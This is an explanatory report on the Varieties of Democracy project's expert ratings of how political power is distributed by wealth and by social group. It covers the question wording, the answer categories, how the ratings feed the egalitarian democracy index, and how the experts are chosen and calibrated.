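# Expert ratings of how political power is distributed by wealth and social group

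## What V-Dem is and why it asks who holds political power

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that publishes yearly data on political institutions in about 180 countries. Among several hundred other questions, it asks people who know a country well how evenly its inhabitants share political power. This report covers two of the resulting scores. The wealth indicator, which V-Dem calls "Power distributed by socioeconomic position", measures how equal rich and poor people are in political power. The social group indicator, "Power distributed by social group", measures how equal political power is among groups that differ by caste, ethnicity, language, race, region or religion. On both, a higher score means more equal power.

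V-Dem collects such scores because its researchers decided against a single definition of democracy. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) write in *Methodology* that scholars agree on little about what democracy means beyond a vague notion of rule by the people. They distinguish seven principles in the literature, and V-Dem publishes an index from 0 to 1 for five of them. The electoral index covers whether rulers answer to citizens through elections. The liberal index covers whether individuals and minorities are protected from the state and the majority. The participatory index covers citizens' active part in politics, through voting and in other ways, and the deliberative index covers the quality of public argument. The egalitarian index, which includes the wealth and social group indicators, covers whether all groups can actually use their political rights. The researchers found no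 defensible way to fully measure the other two principles, majority rule and consensus.

V-Dem published the current release, version 16, in March 2026. It runs through 2025, and its oldest series begin in 1789. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) lists 531 indicators that each score one question, 251 indices that combine indicators, and 62 indicators from other sources. V-Dem's steering committee counts 179 countries with scores for 2025. A press release on the German science news service idw gives 202, which includes states that no longer exist, such as Bavaria and East Germany.

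V-Dem re-estimates the whole series for every release. Experts may correct their old ratings, and some leave while others join, so a country's score for 1990 can change between releases even when nobody has learned anything new about 1990. V-Dem therefore warns users against comparing index values across releases.

### Facts from records and judgments by experts

Some of the 531 indicators cover facts that research assistants can look up in constitutions, election handbooks and other datasets, such as the minimum voting age or whether an upper chamber exists. Even for these, they sometimes have to estimate. According to the *Codebook* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025), V-Dem enters 50% for the share of adults with the right to vote where all men and no women have it. Where the law once tied the vote to property or literacy, staff estimate the share from surviving statistics on wealth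 and schooling.

V-Dem relies on country experts, mostly academics, for questions that can't be answered from records, such as how much influence poor people have over policy. Typically, five or more experts rate each indicator independently, and a statistical model combines their ratings into one score with a margin of uncertainty. The file of individual experts' ratings covers 273 indicators, about half of the total. Experts rate both the wealth and social group indicators, whose scores have no natural unit. Zero is roughly the average over all countries and years, and nearly all values lie between −5 and 5.

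Records are best at showing what the law provides, while experts can judge what happens in practice. Where V-Dem measures both, its indices rely mainly on the measure of practice, because Coppedge and colleagues want them to portray the "real situation on the ground". For example, a country can abolish every legal privilege of wealth while its rich citizens still hold most of the political power, and only an indicator of practice could show this.

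### The egalitarian idea of democracy

A worker and a factory owner may each have one vote, but an owner who can also pay for campaigns, telephone a minister and spare the time to sit on a party committee has much more influence. The egalitarian principle starts from this gap. Coppedge and colleagues write that material and immaterial inequalities inhibit the actual use of formal political rights, and the main examples are gross inequalities of health, education or income. Ideally, people from every group would be equally able to take part, hold office, put issues on the agenda and influence policy.

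Few political scientists would say that any country meets this ideal. *Political Equality* (2022), a paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, describes politics even in advanced democracies as an elite activity, concentrated among people with education and material resources. An index that measured only free elections and civil liberties would give these countries high scores without showing that concentration.

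Sigman and Lindberg (2018) made the principle measurable in *Democracy for All*. They define an egalitarian democracy as one that protects rights and freedoms equally in practice, distributes resources so that all citizens can participate meaningfully in politics, and lets all individuals and social groups influence how the country is governed.

Coppedge and colleagues say they keep the causes of democracy out of its definition, except where one attribute of democracy affects another. A critic could object that schooling and health, which they include as resources, are causes of political influence and not parts of democracy. This objection is weak against the wealth and social group indicators, for which experts rate influence directly.

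It is also useful to ask about power separately because inferring it from the distribution of resources such as schools and clinics would give the wrong answer for some countries. Sigman and Lindberg plotted equality of resources against equality of access to power, using country averages for 1990 to 2012. The two went together in most places, but in a number of countries in Central Asia and the Middle East, resources were much more equal than power. They think this is probably because a small group of powerholders hands out oil revenue or other resources to keep its position. In India and several African countries, power was more equal than resources.

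V-Dem's indicators of who holds power once formed part of its index of equal resources. They have had a separate index only since version 7, in 2017.

### How the indicators enter the published indices

Ten indicators feed the egalitarian side of V-Dem's scheme, by way of three intermediate indices.

| Intermediate index | Indicators in it |
|---|---|
| Equal access (to power) | Power distributed by socioeconomic position; by social group; by gender |
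| Equal protection | Equality of civil liberties between social classes; between social groups; share of the population with weaker civil liberties |
| Equal distribution of resources | Equality of education; equality of health; universal or means-tested welfare; spending on public goods or on particular groups |

V-Dem builds the equal access index by running a factor analysis on its three indicators. This technique treats the indicators as imperfect measures of one underlying quality, here equality of access to power, and estimates that quality from what they have in common. V-Dem repeats the analysis 600 times with different plausible values of the indicators, so that the index reflects the experts' uncertainty, and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

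The document that sets out this structure prints a number beside each indicator: 0.574 for gender, 0.479 for social group and 0.454 for wealth. V-Dem (2026) labels these uniqueness scores, meaning the variance that an indicator does not share with the others. Reading them as factor loadings, which measure how closely an indicator follows the underlying quality, would wrongly suggest that gender counts most. If each indicator has a total variance of one, subtracting its uniqueness leaves the shared part: 55% for wealth, 52% for social group and 43% for gender. The loadings are the square roots of these shares, about 0.74, 0.72 and 0.65, so the wealth indicator has the closest tie to the index and gender the loosest.

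These percentages are approximate. Two uniqueness scores elsewhere in the document exceed 1, which is impossible for a share of variance, though both belong to an index of presidential power whose estimation had technical problems in the previous release. The three scores for equal access have been steady; V-Dem reported 0.563, 0.481 and 0.451 for version 13.

An indicator can have high uniqueness even when the experts' ratings are correct. A country where ethnic groups share power evenly but the rich dominate the poor will correctly score high on one indicator and low on the other. The index combines the two scores into a middling value.

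The next step is simple. V-Dem averages equal access, equal protection and equal distribution of resources into the egalitarian component. It then combines this component with the electoral index to obtain the egalitarian democracy index:

DI = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × HPC + 0.5 × P^1.585 × HPC

P stands for the electoral index and HPC ("high principle component") for the egalitarian component, each between 0 and 1. The formula is a compromise between two views of how to define egalitarian democracy. One view holds that elections and equality are both necessary, so a country that lacks either is not an egalitarian democracy, and the formula reflects this by multiplying the two terms. The other holds that each has some worth without the other, and the formula reflects this by adding them. V-Dem gives half the weight to the product and half to the two separate terms.

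Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with perfect equality and an electoral score of 0.5 would also receive 0.5 overall. An electoral score of 0.5 is roughly the point at which people begin to call a country an electoral democracy. Setting HPC to 1 and DI to 0.5 gives 0.75 × P^p = 0.25. Because P is 0.5, 0.5^p must equal one third, so p is 1.585.

A country with perfect equality but no electoral democracy scores 0.25. Sigman and Lindberg concede that one could instead treat elections as a hard requirement and drop the additive terms, which would give such a country a score of zero. They note that anyone who prefers this version can calculate it from the published components.

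### A worked example

V-Dem gave the United States an electoral score of 0.74 for 2025. Suppose a country with the same electoral score had invented scores of 0.80 for equal protection, 0.70 for equal distribution of resources and 0.60 for equal access. Its egalitarian component is the average of those three, 0.70. Raising 0.74 to the power 1.585 gives 0.620, and the formula gives 0.155 + 0.175 + 0.217 = 0.547.

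A fall of one standard deviation in the wealth indicator would be a very large change. In Sigman and Lindberg's data, one standard deviation was 1.45 points, roughly the distance between an average country and one in the bottom sixth. The uniqueness scores imply that such a fall, with everything else unchanged, would lower the underlying quality by about 0.4 of a standard deviation and the equal access index from 0.60 to about 0.44.

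| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Equal protection | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Equal distribution of resources | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Egalitarian component (average) | 0.700 | 0.647 |
| Electoral index | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Egalitarian democracy index | 0.547 | 0.517 |

The drop of 0.16 in equal access lowers the top index by 0.03, because averaging removes two thirds of the drop and the last formula removes almost half of the remainder. A fall a quarter as large in the wealth indicator would lower the top index by less than 0.01.

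A change of 0.03 is also small compared with the uncertainty in the electoral score alone. V-Dem's 68% credible interval for that score, the range with a 68% probability of containing the true value, runs from 0.69 to 0.79. With the egalitarian component fixed at 0.70, those two ends give an egalitarian democracy index of 0.51 and 0.59. An observer who saw only that index could not tell a steep loss of power by the poor from measurement noise. In practice, such a loss would probably lower other indicators too, such as social class equality in civil liberties, and the index would then fall further.

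Elections affect the index much more. The American electoral score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 between 2024 and 2025, and in the invented country that change alone would have lowered the index by about 0.08, nearly three times the effect of the collapse in the wealth indicator. Under the formula, a given change in the egalitarian component also has three times the effect in a country with a perfect electoral score as in one with a score of zero, so growing inequality of power lowers the index least in dictatorships.

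Real data show the same imbalance. Sigman and Lindberg found that the egalitarian democracy index correlated at 0.95 with the electoral index, but at 0.86 with its own egalitarian component. The wealth indicator correlated at 0.92 with equal access, 0.85 with the egalitarian component and only 0.71 with the egalitarian democracy index. The corresponding figures for the social group indicator were 0.87, 0.80 and 0.75. The two indicators are therefore better than the egalitarian democracy index for tracking how power moves between rich and poor, or between social groups.

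## The two questions and their answer categories

Each score begins with an expert choosing one of five answers, numbered 0 to 4. The choice depends on what V-Dem means by political power, so experts read a definition before they see the questions.

### What V-Dem means by political power

In the codebook, Coppedge and colleagues define political equality as "the extent to which members of a polity possess equal political power". Since nobody can observe political power directly, experts infer it from six signs. A group has power to the extent that its members vote and otherwise take part in politics, belong to civil society organisations, have representatives in government, set the political agenda, influence decisions, and influence how officials carry them out. If these signs conflict, experts should report the overall picture.

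The definition leaves experts to decide how much weight to give each sign of power. Suppose that poor people in some country vote more often than rich people and hold a third of the seats in parliament, yet every government passes the tax laws that business owners want. Following the same instructions, one expert could focus on turnout and seats and judge the country fairly equal, while another could focus on tax law and conclude that the rich are in control. Experts with little inside knowledge will probably rely on turnout and seats, because these are easier to see than influence over the agenda.

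V-Dem tells experts to ignore the difference in power between officeholders and other citizens, which exists in every large society, and to rate only how power is divided among identifiable groups. If experts follow this instruction, a president who starts to rule by decree lowers neither score unless the change also shifts power between rich and poor or between social groups.

### The wealth question

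V-Dem asks, "Is political power distributed according to socioeconomic position?" In a clarification, it tells experts to rate how much wealth and income translate into political power, not how unequal wealth and income are. A country with enormous fortunes could therefore receive the top rating if money bought no influence there. The five answers describe three broad strata.

| Answer | Wealthy people | People of average income | Poorer people |
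|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A "virtual monopoly" on power | Almost no influence | Almost no influence |
| 1 | A "dominant hold" | Little say | Essentially no influence |
| 2 | A "very strong hold" | Some influence, but only on issues that matter less to the wealthy | The same as people of average income |
| 3 | More power than others | Almost as much influence as the wealthy | A significant degree of power |
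| 4 | No more power than others | Roughly equal power | Roughly equal power |

The answer categories have the same wording in the 2021 and 2025 codebooks, so changes in the scores between those years can't come from a change in the categories. WeSISpedia's *Power distributed by socioeconomic position*, an entry in a data catalogue hosted at the University of Bremen, reproduces the 2021 categories.

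The steps between the answers are uneven. From 0 to 1, only people of average income gain influence, and they gain little. Poorer people go from "almost no influence" to "essentially no influence", which is no gain. The step from 2 to 3 is much larger, because people of average income go from having a say only on matters the wealthy care less about to being almost level with the wealthy. No answer fits a country where people of average income have a real but clearly smaller say over taxes and wages, or one where the middle class is nearly level with the rich while the poor have no influence, so experts on such countries have to pick the nearest answer.

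If rich and poor people want the same policy and the government adopts it, that is not evidence that the poor have power. To choose between answers 2 and 3, an expert therefore has to look at issues on which the wealthy had something to lose and see whether anyone else ever got their way. This is hard because the expert must know what the wealthy wanted as well as what the government did.

V-Dem sets no income or wealth at which a person becomes "wealthy", and this matters most at the top of the wealth distribution. For example, the richest million people in a country of ten million might dominate politics through parties, donations and professional associations. Over a decade, forty of them might take control of the ministries and the main newspapers, while the other 999,960 lose their influence. Power would be far more concentrated, but people of average income would still have little say,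 so an expert could reasonably answer 1 in both periods. An expert could even raise the rating because most wealthy people would no longer have more power than anyone else. The same difficulty would arise with any very small group, including the people who control advanced AI.

A separate V-Dem survey comes closer to measuring the power of small groups. Experts identify the groups that support a regime and whose withdrawal of support would substantially increase the chance that it loses power. But these questions concern a regime's survival, and a group can greatly influence policy without being able to bring down a government.

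The wealth scale also stops at equality, with no answer for countries where the rich have less power than others, as they might after a revolution that expropriated them. V-Dem's question on sexual orientation does have a top answer of this kind, for countries where openly lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people have somewhat more power than heterosexuals. In a country where the rich had less power, the first half of answer 4, that the wealthy have no more power than anyone else, would be true, but the second half, that power is roughly equal across economic groups, would be false.

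### The social group question

The second question is "Is political power distributed according to social groups?" V-Dem defines a social group by a single trait, such as caste or religion, or by a combination of traits, but excludes groups based on wealth or sexual orientation. The relevant groups are those that people living in the country see as different in ways that may matter politically, so they can vary between countries and over time.

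V-Dem doesn't give experts a list of groups. Marquardt (2021), in *Measuring politically-relevant identity, with and without groups*, uses an invented country to show why this can help. Two ethnic groups each make up half of the population, and two thirds of each group belong to a favoured religion. One ethnic group holds the executive offices, but access to power depends on religion. A dataset organised by ethnicity would count everyone in the governing ethnic group as included and everyone else as excluded. This would misclassify half of the population: the 17% who share the rulers' ethnicity but not the favoured religion, and the 33% who share the favoured religion but not the rulers' ethnicity. A V-Dem expert can instead answer with religion in mind.

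The disadvantage is that two experts on the same country may have different divisions in mind, and their answers don't show which. Marquardt adds that this freedom makes it harder to compare countries.

| Answer | Who holds political power |
|---|---|
| 0 | One group, a minority of the population, has an institutionalised monopoly |
| 1 | Several groups, together a minority, have an institutionalised monopoly |
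| 2 | Several groups, together a majority, have an institutionalised monopoly |
| 3 | All groups have some power but some have more, or groups take turns and every significant group gets one |
| 4 | All groups have roughly equal power, or there are no strong differences between groups |

By "institutionalised", V-Dem means that the monopoly is not subject to frequent change.

V-Dem's question on gender has a much simpler scale, which varies only in degree, from a near-monopoly on power by men to rough equality. The social group scale mixes three things: whether the dominant groups are a minority or a majority, whether their hold on power is institutionalised, and whether group identity matters to politics. Marquardt calls the social group indicator multidimensional because it reflects both how many people share power and how severely the others are excluded.

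Mixing these produces some odd rankings. If one group with 40% of the population monopolises power, the answer is 0. If five small groups with 10% between them do so, the answer is 1, even though far fewer people belong to the ruling groups. A coalition that grows from 49% to 51% of the population moves the answer from 1 to 2, but further growth to 95% leaves it at 2. Marquardt writes that V-Dem does not directly account for the size of groups. This is nearly right, but answers 1 and 2 do differ by whether the groups in power make up more than half the population.

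The answers also leave out some cases. The most important is a single majority group that monopolises power, such as an ethnic group with 80% of the population that excludes everyone else. Answer 0 is for a single minority group, and answers 1 and 2 are for several groups, though an expert would probably choose 2 as the closest. The answers also don't cover small groups that overthrow one another every few years while the majority never holds power. This arrangement is too unstable for answers 0 to 2 and too exclusive for answer 3.

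Answer 4 covers both countries where nobody cares about ethnicity or religion and countries where rival communities have bargained their way to equal power, perhaps with a fixed share of cabinet posts for each religion. But it ends with the statement that group characteristics are not relevant to politics, which is false where religion determines who may become a minister. Our World in Data's *Equality of political power across social groups (central estimate)* (2026), which republishes the V-Dem scores, resolves the conflict in its summary by describing groups that "are irrelevant to politics or have similar political power". This reading is more sensible, but experts who take the final sentence of answer 4 literally will rate a country with equal quotas as a 3.

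### Hard cases

**An ethnically uniform dictatorship.** Suppose that one family and its party control a country where everyone has the same language, religion and ethnicity. Under the question's wording, the social group answer is 4, because there are no group differences to speak of. Many experts would find it strange to give a dictatorship the best rating. Marquardt reports that V-Dem's experts do interpret such cases, including North Korea, as highly exclusive. A low rating could perhaps be justified if the rulers all came from one region or hereditary class. Otherwise, a low rating measures repression, for which V-Dem has many other indicators.

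When two groups of equal size alternate in office, and whichever governs controls most of the power, V-Dem assigns answer 3, the same answer as for countries where every group always has some share. This is defensible because neither group loses permanently, but it makes the rating depend on events over many years. If the first group has governed for six years since independence, an expert can't know whether this is the first turn or the start of an institutionalised monopoly. The expert can tell once power first changes hands, and might then revise the ratings for the earlier years.

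In some countries, foreign workers outnumber citizens and have no political rights. If they count, the answer is 0 or 1 because a minority monopolises power, but it could be 4 if only citizens count. V-Dem's definition refers to "members of a polity", which leaves it unclear whether foreign workers are included. Marquardt thinks V-Dem's experts probably do include non-citizens in Oman and Qatar.

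**A rich ethnic minority without office.** Suppose that a minority with 3% of the population owns most large companies but has no seats in government. If its money buys policy, it has some political power, and the social group answer may be 3. The wealth answer will be low, perhaps 1. If a new government then refuses the money and ignores the owners, political power becomes less equal between ethnic groups and more equal between rich and poor, so the two ratings should move in opposite directions. The changes would partly cancel in the equal access index.

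This case also raises the question of what equality means between groups of different sizes. If the 3% and the 97% had equal power as blocs, each member of the minority would have about 32 times as much power as a member of the majority. In its question on sexual orientation, V-Dem tells experts to compare power per person. It gives no such instruction in the wealth and social group questions, though comparing power per person is surely the more natural reading, particularly for the wealthy, who are few in any country.

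Junior army officers from modest families might seize power in a poor country and exclude everyone else from politics, including merchants and landowners. Wealth would then bring no political advantage, so the first half of answer 4 on the wealth question would be true. The second half, that power is equal across economic groups, depends on how an expert regards the officers. If the expert sees them simply as office-holders, the expert should disregard their extra power, under the instructions, and answer 4. If the expert sees them as representatives of people of average income, that group has most of the power, and no answer fits.

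Ten years later, the officers have taken over the mines and the banks. The same people govern in the same way, but they are now the wealthiest people in the country, so a straightforward reading of the categories gives 0. The clarification supports a higher rating, because it is about wealth that leads to political power, and the officers gained their wealth through the power they already held. An expert who follows the clarification could keep the rating high, while one who looks only at who governs would lower it to 0.

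### Shares of power and total power

Both questions concern how a society divides political power, not how much power its people have in total. If influence over what the government does could be measured in points, a country where a typical rich person, a typical person of average income and a typical poor person each had 50 points would divide power as equally as a country where each had one point. Both countries should therefore receive a 4 on the wealth question.

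A score can rise even when everybody loses power. Suppose a crackdown cuts a typical rich person's influence from 60 points to 6 and a typical poor person's from 20 to 5. The rich person's influence falls from three times the poor person's to 1.2 times. By the question's standard, political equality has improved, although the poor have lost three quarters of their influence.

V-Dem does ask about absolute levels elsewhere. For access to justice, experts rate men and women separately, and V-Dem clarifies that a country can receive the lowest rating for both even if they are equally badly off. The questions on political power have no such clarification, and some of their answers mix absolute levels with comparisons. On the wealth question, "almost no influence" and "some degree of influence" describe amounts, while "no more political power" describes a comparison. In a dictatorship where labourers,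 shopkeepers and millionaires all have no say, half of answer 0 is true because people of average and lower income have almost no influence. Half of answer 4 is also true because the wealthy have no more power than people of average or lower income.

There is some evidence that experts consider a country's overall level of inclusion when they rate social groups. Marquardt used a regression to test how well several characteristics of a country predict its score on the social group indicator. The characteristics included a separate measure of how much of the population belongs to ethnic groups represented in the executive, along with ethnic and religious diversity, income and population. The strongest predictors were V-Dem's own indices of civil liberties and electoral democracy. Marquardt concludes that experts do take overall inclusion into account. Another explanation is that free countries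 do share power more equally among groups, perhaps because excluded groups can organise and vote there. The regression can't separate these explanations, though the low ratings for uniform dictatorships suggest that Marquardt is at least partly right.

If he is, the indicator partly measures democracy in general. That would make it more sensitive to a loss of power by all citizens than its wording implies, and less reliable as a measure of equality between groups.

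### Questions on civil liberties, services, jobs and contracts

V-Dem has several other questions about rich and poor that are easy to confuse with the wealth question. For civil liberties, experts compare poor people with rich people on access to justice, private property rights, freedom of movement and freedom from forced labour. The answers range from "much fewer" liberties for poor people to the same level as rich people. This comparison is also relative, but it covers how the state treats people rather than how much influence they have over it. A government could give poor people fair trials and secure land titles while ignoring their views on every policy. *Poor and powerless* (2018), a study of income inequality in up to 136 countries, therefore analyses political power and civil liberties as separate outcomes.

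Three further questions cover access to basic public services, state jobs and state business opportunities such as procurement contracts. Their answers have numerical limits.

| Answer | Share of the population that lacks access because of poverty or low income |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% or more |
| 1 | At least 25% |
| 2 | 10 to 25% |
| 3 | 5 to 10% |
| 4 | Less than 5% |

For jobs and contracts, experts consider only whether otherwise qualified people lack access. Numerical limits help experts apply the same standard in different countries, and a researcher could check some of the answers against household surveys, which nobody can do for a "dominant hold" on power. But the limits apply only to exclusion that poverty causes. If a ruler gives every large contract to twenty friends, a qualified middle-class builder loses out for lack of connections, and an expert could fairly answer that poverty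 excludes almost nobody.

V-Dem asks a parallel set of questions about social groups. Vaccaro (2022), in *Ethnic dominance and exclusion*, describes how V-Dem combines the social group indicator for political power with four others, on civil liberties, services, state jobs and state business, into an index of exclusion by social group. The survey on exclusion defines social groups slightly differently, adding migration status to the traits that can define one. A country that denies migrants schools and clinics should therefore do badly on the question about services, but its rating for political power depends on whether the expert counts migrants as a social group.

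## How country experts are chosen and how they give ratings

The wealth and social group questions belong to a survey on political equality, one of about 15 surveys that V-Dem divides among its experts. John Gerring, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was responsible for this survey when the team wrote the questions (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues 2026, *Organization and Management*). V-Dem still updates it. For the 2025 release, V-Dem skipped the survey on exclusion, which includes the questions about services, jobs and contracts, and it no longer lists that survey as active.

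V-Dem tested its questionnaire in 2011 in twelve countries, two from each of six regions. In each region, it picked one country that looked easy to rate and one that looked hard, such as Mexico and Suriname. After the trial, the team dropped or rewrote the weakest questions and concluded that each question needed more experts per country.

### Finding five experts

When worldwide data collection began in 2012, V-Dem's regional managers, who are typically professors working in the region, listed 100 to 200 possible experts for most countries. V-Dem has since considered more than 30,000 people and recruited over 5,000. New names come from current experts and the project's academic contacts, and from 2019 to 2025 V-Dem often advertised openly as well. Coppedge and colleagues give five criteria for choosing among candidates:

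1. Candidates need expertise in the subject of the survey. An advanced degree or a list of publications usually shows this, but so can a career as a respected journalist or high court judge.
2. At least three in every five experts on a country should be its nationals or permanent residents.
3. Candidates must be willing to spend time on the survey and think carefully about the questions.
4. Candidates must be impartial. Close ties to a political party, senior officials or a politically affiliated think tank disqualify them, even if the ties are in the past.
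5. The experts on a country should come from a mix of professions and institutions.

V-Dem adopted the rule on nationals and residents to avoid a Western or Northern bias. It makes exceptions where it can't find local experts who are qualified and independent of the government, or where taking part could endanger them. The rule probably affects the scores, because domestic experts tend to judge their countries more harshly than foreign experts do.

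V-Dem aims for five experts on every question in every country and year. It usually recruits seven or more per survey because some never start or don't finish in time. For version 16, the average was 5.1 experts per country and survey, barely above the target. Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem can't always find five for small, little-studied countries, where one person occasionally answers every survey. Few experts elsewhere know more than four of the survey subjects well, so V-Dem has used an average of 38 people per country over the years.

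### Can academics judge the power of the poor?

About three quarters of the experts have a PhD and roughly 70% work at a university, so few of them can be poor. About 30% are women. None of the five criteria concerns an expert's class or ethnic background, so five professors from the capital's dominant ethnic group could meet all five.

V-Dem says it relies on experts because judging political practice, such as how far a legislature actually investigates the executive, requires knowledge of both the concept and the country. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the experts' work as locating hard-to-find information, deciding how much weight it deserves, and summarising it.

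The wealth question is about the whole country, and answering it means comparing the influence of three economic strata. Someone who has read studies of party finance, turnout and tax legislation is better placed to do that than a farm labourer, although the labourer knows better than a professor how local officials treat farm labourers.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people would answer such questions differently. In *Experts, Coders, and Crowds*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2017) compared experts with crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay. The two groups produced substantially different data when a task required knowledge of context and concepts. The choice of raters therefore matters, though we can't tell from the difference alone which group is right.

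Canen and Chakraborty (2025), in *Measuring Democracy Using the Wisdom of the Crowds*, make the case for including non-experts. They argue that experts' judgments are probably highly correlated and that panels are small, so averaging removes less error than it seems to. Suppose that all experts make errors of the same typical size and that the errors of any two correlate at 0.5. The average of n experts is then only as accurate as the average of this many experts with unrelated errors:

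n / (1 + 0.5 × (n − 1))

Five experts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, ten provide as much as 1.8, and no number provides more than two would. With suitable weighting, adding one outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would help more than adding five more professors, even if the variance of the outsider's errors were six times as large. Canen and Chakraborty report large gains in accuracy from applying their method to data on democracy in the United States. The method would be harder to use in most other countries, which may have few suitable participants.

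Shared errors are also difficult to detect from the ratings. Marquardt (2019) and three co-authors found little connection between most personal traits of V-Dem's experts, including gender, and their reliability. But they measured reliability by how much an expert randomly diverges from others who rate the same cases, so if all five experts on a country overlook the same thing, their agreement makes them look reliable.

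Such an error could go either way. Well-off academics might overestimate what poor people gain from the right to vote, or they might overestimate elite influence because they know the research on it so well. The rule on impartiality probably makes the task harder, since it excludes party treasurers and senior officials, who may have watched donors influence policy. V-Dem has good reason to exclude them, but the remaining experts have to judge private influence from the outside.

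### The rating form

V-Dem emails experts before a round so they can prepare, and again when the surveys open. Each expert logs in with a random username and sees only the surveys V-Dem recruited them for. The form is available in English, French, Spanish and Russian, and 81% of experts use the English version. The pay is small and depends on how many surveys an expert completes.

For each question, the form shows the answer categories, any clarifications and a row of years. Experts can't enter a value such as 1.5, even if they think a country lies between two answers. An expert's ratings could therefore stay the same for a decade while power gradually shifts, until the expert decides the next category fits better.

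Experts can click and drag to apply one answer to a long period, such as 1900 to 1945, instead of rating each year separately. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) write in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that the system doesn't record when experts do this. Forty-six identical ratings could therefore come from 46 separate decisions or from one. A single decision is much more likely, and V-Dem allows for this when it calculates the scores. Experts can also enter the exact date of a change within a year, but many rate whole years.

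For each rating, experts also state how confident they are that it is correct, on a scale from 1 to 100. The scale includes short descriptions of what 20, 40, 60, 80, 90 and 100 mean. Each section ends with a comment field where experts can mention questions they found unclear or hard to answer.

Experts work alone and may contact V-Dem's staff only about the process. Their answers go straight into a database, and staff avoid changing them, because disagreement among experts shows how uncertain a score is.

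After each round, staff look for signs of careless work, such as giving the same answer to many questions where other experts report change, or entering a repeating sequence of numbers. Since version 13, an algorithm has also compared each expert's new ratings with their earlier habits and with other experts' ratings. The searches for sudden jumps and large revisions typically lead staff to examine less than 1% of the 1,200 to 1,700 experts who take part in each round. In over ten years, V-Dem has excluded the ratings of fewer than a dozen people.

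Staff check suspicious ratings against written accounts of the country and known events such as coups and revolutions. This works less well when influence over policy shifts quietly, because there may be no such event to check against. An expert who noticed the shift before everyone else could look careless, but V-Dem excludes so few experts that this is unlikely to matter much.

### Linking countries

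Most experts rate only one country. If Danish experts answer 3 on the wealth question and Brazilian experts answer 1, wealthy and poor people may share power more equally in Denmark, or the Brazilian experts may apply a stricter standard. V-Dem uses three kinds of additional ratings to tell these two explanations apart.

| Device | What experts rate | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge coding | At least one other country over a long period, usually from 1900 or 2005 to the present | About 600 experts, who rate 2.5 countries on average |
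| Lateral coding | Several other countries, usually on a single date, 1 January 2012 | About 350 experts, who covered 5.5 countries on average |
| Anchoring vignettes | Short descriptions of invented countries | 599 experts in the first round and 1,400 in the second; now available for nearly all questions |

About 12% of all experts are bridge coders. The total of 600 is approximate, and Coppedge and colleagues also give 700. V-Dem used to encourage bridge coders to choose a country with a very different history from their own, which showed how they used more of the scale. It now asks them to rate countries that have few bridge coders. Nearly every country has at least one expert who has also rated another country on the same question, but Coppedge and colleagues say this is not enough to make the scores fully comparable.

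Lateral coding was less work, and some experts rated as many as 14 countries. But their 2012 ratings sometimes differed so much from those of a country's regular experts that the country's score jumped for that year alone. Since version 10, V-Dem has therefore used lateral ratings only to learn how experts use the scale. Pemstein and colleagues concede that this loses some accuracy in principle, because ratings from less knowledgeable experts can still improve an average.

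Anchoring vignettes require no knowledge of any real country, so every expert can rate them. V-Dem leaves out names and dates and tries to place each invented country near the boundary between two answers, where differences in standards show most clearly. The following vignette is invented for this report and is not one of V-Dem's:

> In Country A, most ministers come from wealthy families. They consult the owners of large businesses before changing taxes or land law, and drop proposals the owners oppose. Teachers and office workers have associations that meet ministers regularly. These associations recently won longer library hours and cheaper bus fares, which wealthy people cared little about. Farm labourers and street vendors write to ministers but rarely receive an answer.

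This country lies between answers 1 and 2 on the wealth question. Under both answers, the wealthy control the most important decisions. People of average income have some influence on minor issues, which fits answer 2, but poorer people have essentially none, which fits answer 1. If one expert chooses 1 and another 2, they must be applying the categories differently, since both have read the same text. They may also apply them differently when rating real countries.

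A vignette can't show whether an expert would notice the same facts in a real country. Experts can read in the vignette that ministers drop proposals that business owners oppose, but in a real country this is often the hardest fact for them to learn.

Experts may skip the vignettes. Those who take part receive them for a random selection of the questions they have answered, typically 20%. Pemstein and colleagues report that the response rate among returning experts is often close to 80%. When experts disagree about which of two invented countries should score higher, the vignettes are probably unclear, and V-Dem writes new ones.

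### New experts and revised ratings

About 2,000 experts took part in the first round, and nearly all rated their country for every year from 1900 to 2012. Some later stopped, and V-Dem recruited replacements, who generally rate only 2005 onward, so the group that rated a country for 1950 can differ considerably from the group that rates it for recent years.

New experts may also judge by different standards. Someone whose ratings start with the year 1900, when many countries denied poor people the vote, may consider 2005 fairly equal. Someone whose ratings start with 2005 may rate that year lower without that comparison in mind. If the second person replaces the first, the average rating falls even though the country has not changed.

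Since version 10, V-Dem has asked new experts to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, and it uses these ratings only to learn how the experts apply the scale. For earlier replacements, it makes a statistical adjustment instead. Pemstein and colleagues report that the new experts' ratings are closer to the original group's than the earlier replacements' ratings were.

For the years before 1900, V-Dem generally relies on one historian per country, occasionally two. These historians also rate about 20 later years, usually 1900 to 1920, so that V-Dem can compare their standards with those of the modern experts. The historians tend to give higher ratings than the modern experts for the same years, probably because they are used to much less democratic times.

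Experts can correct old ratings only if they have found better information, according to V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For example, court records might reveal in 2026 that a few families had dictated tax policy in 2022, and an expert could then lower the rating for 2022. The correction makes the historical record more accurate but comes too late for anyone who needed a warning in 2022. V-Dem examines an expert's revisions only when they are unusually large, shift ratings on many questions in the same direction and disagree with other experts' ratings.

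### Anonymity

V-Dem doesn't publish its experts' names and neither confirms nor denies that a particular person took part. It stores their identities on encrypted servers, separately from the ratings. EU privacy law requires some of this protection, but the main reason for it is that experts and their relatives could be in danger in a repressive country, and nobody can predict which countries will become repressive. Governments also have an incentive to influence the ratings, because international organisations use V-Dem's data in ways that can affect a country's standing. Only the historians who rated the distant past may choose to have their names published.

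Anonymity probably leads experts to answer the wealth question more honestly. For example, a professor whose university depends on a rich donor might hesitate to write that the rich control the country if the donor could find out.

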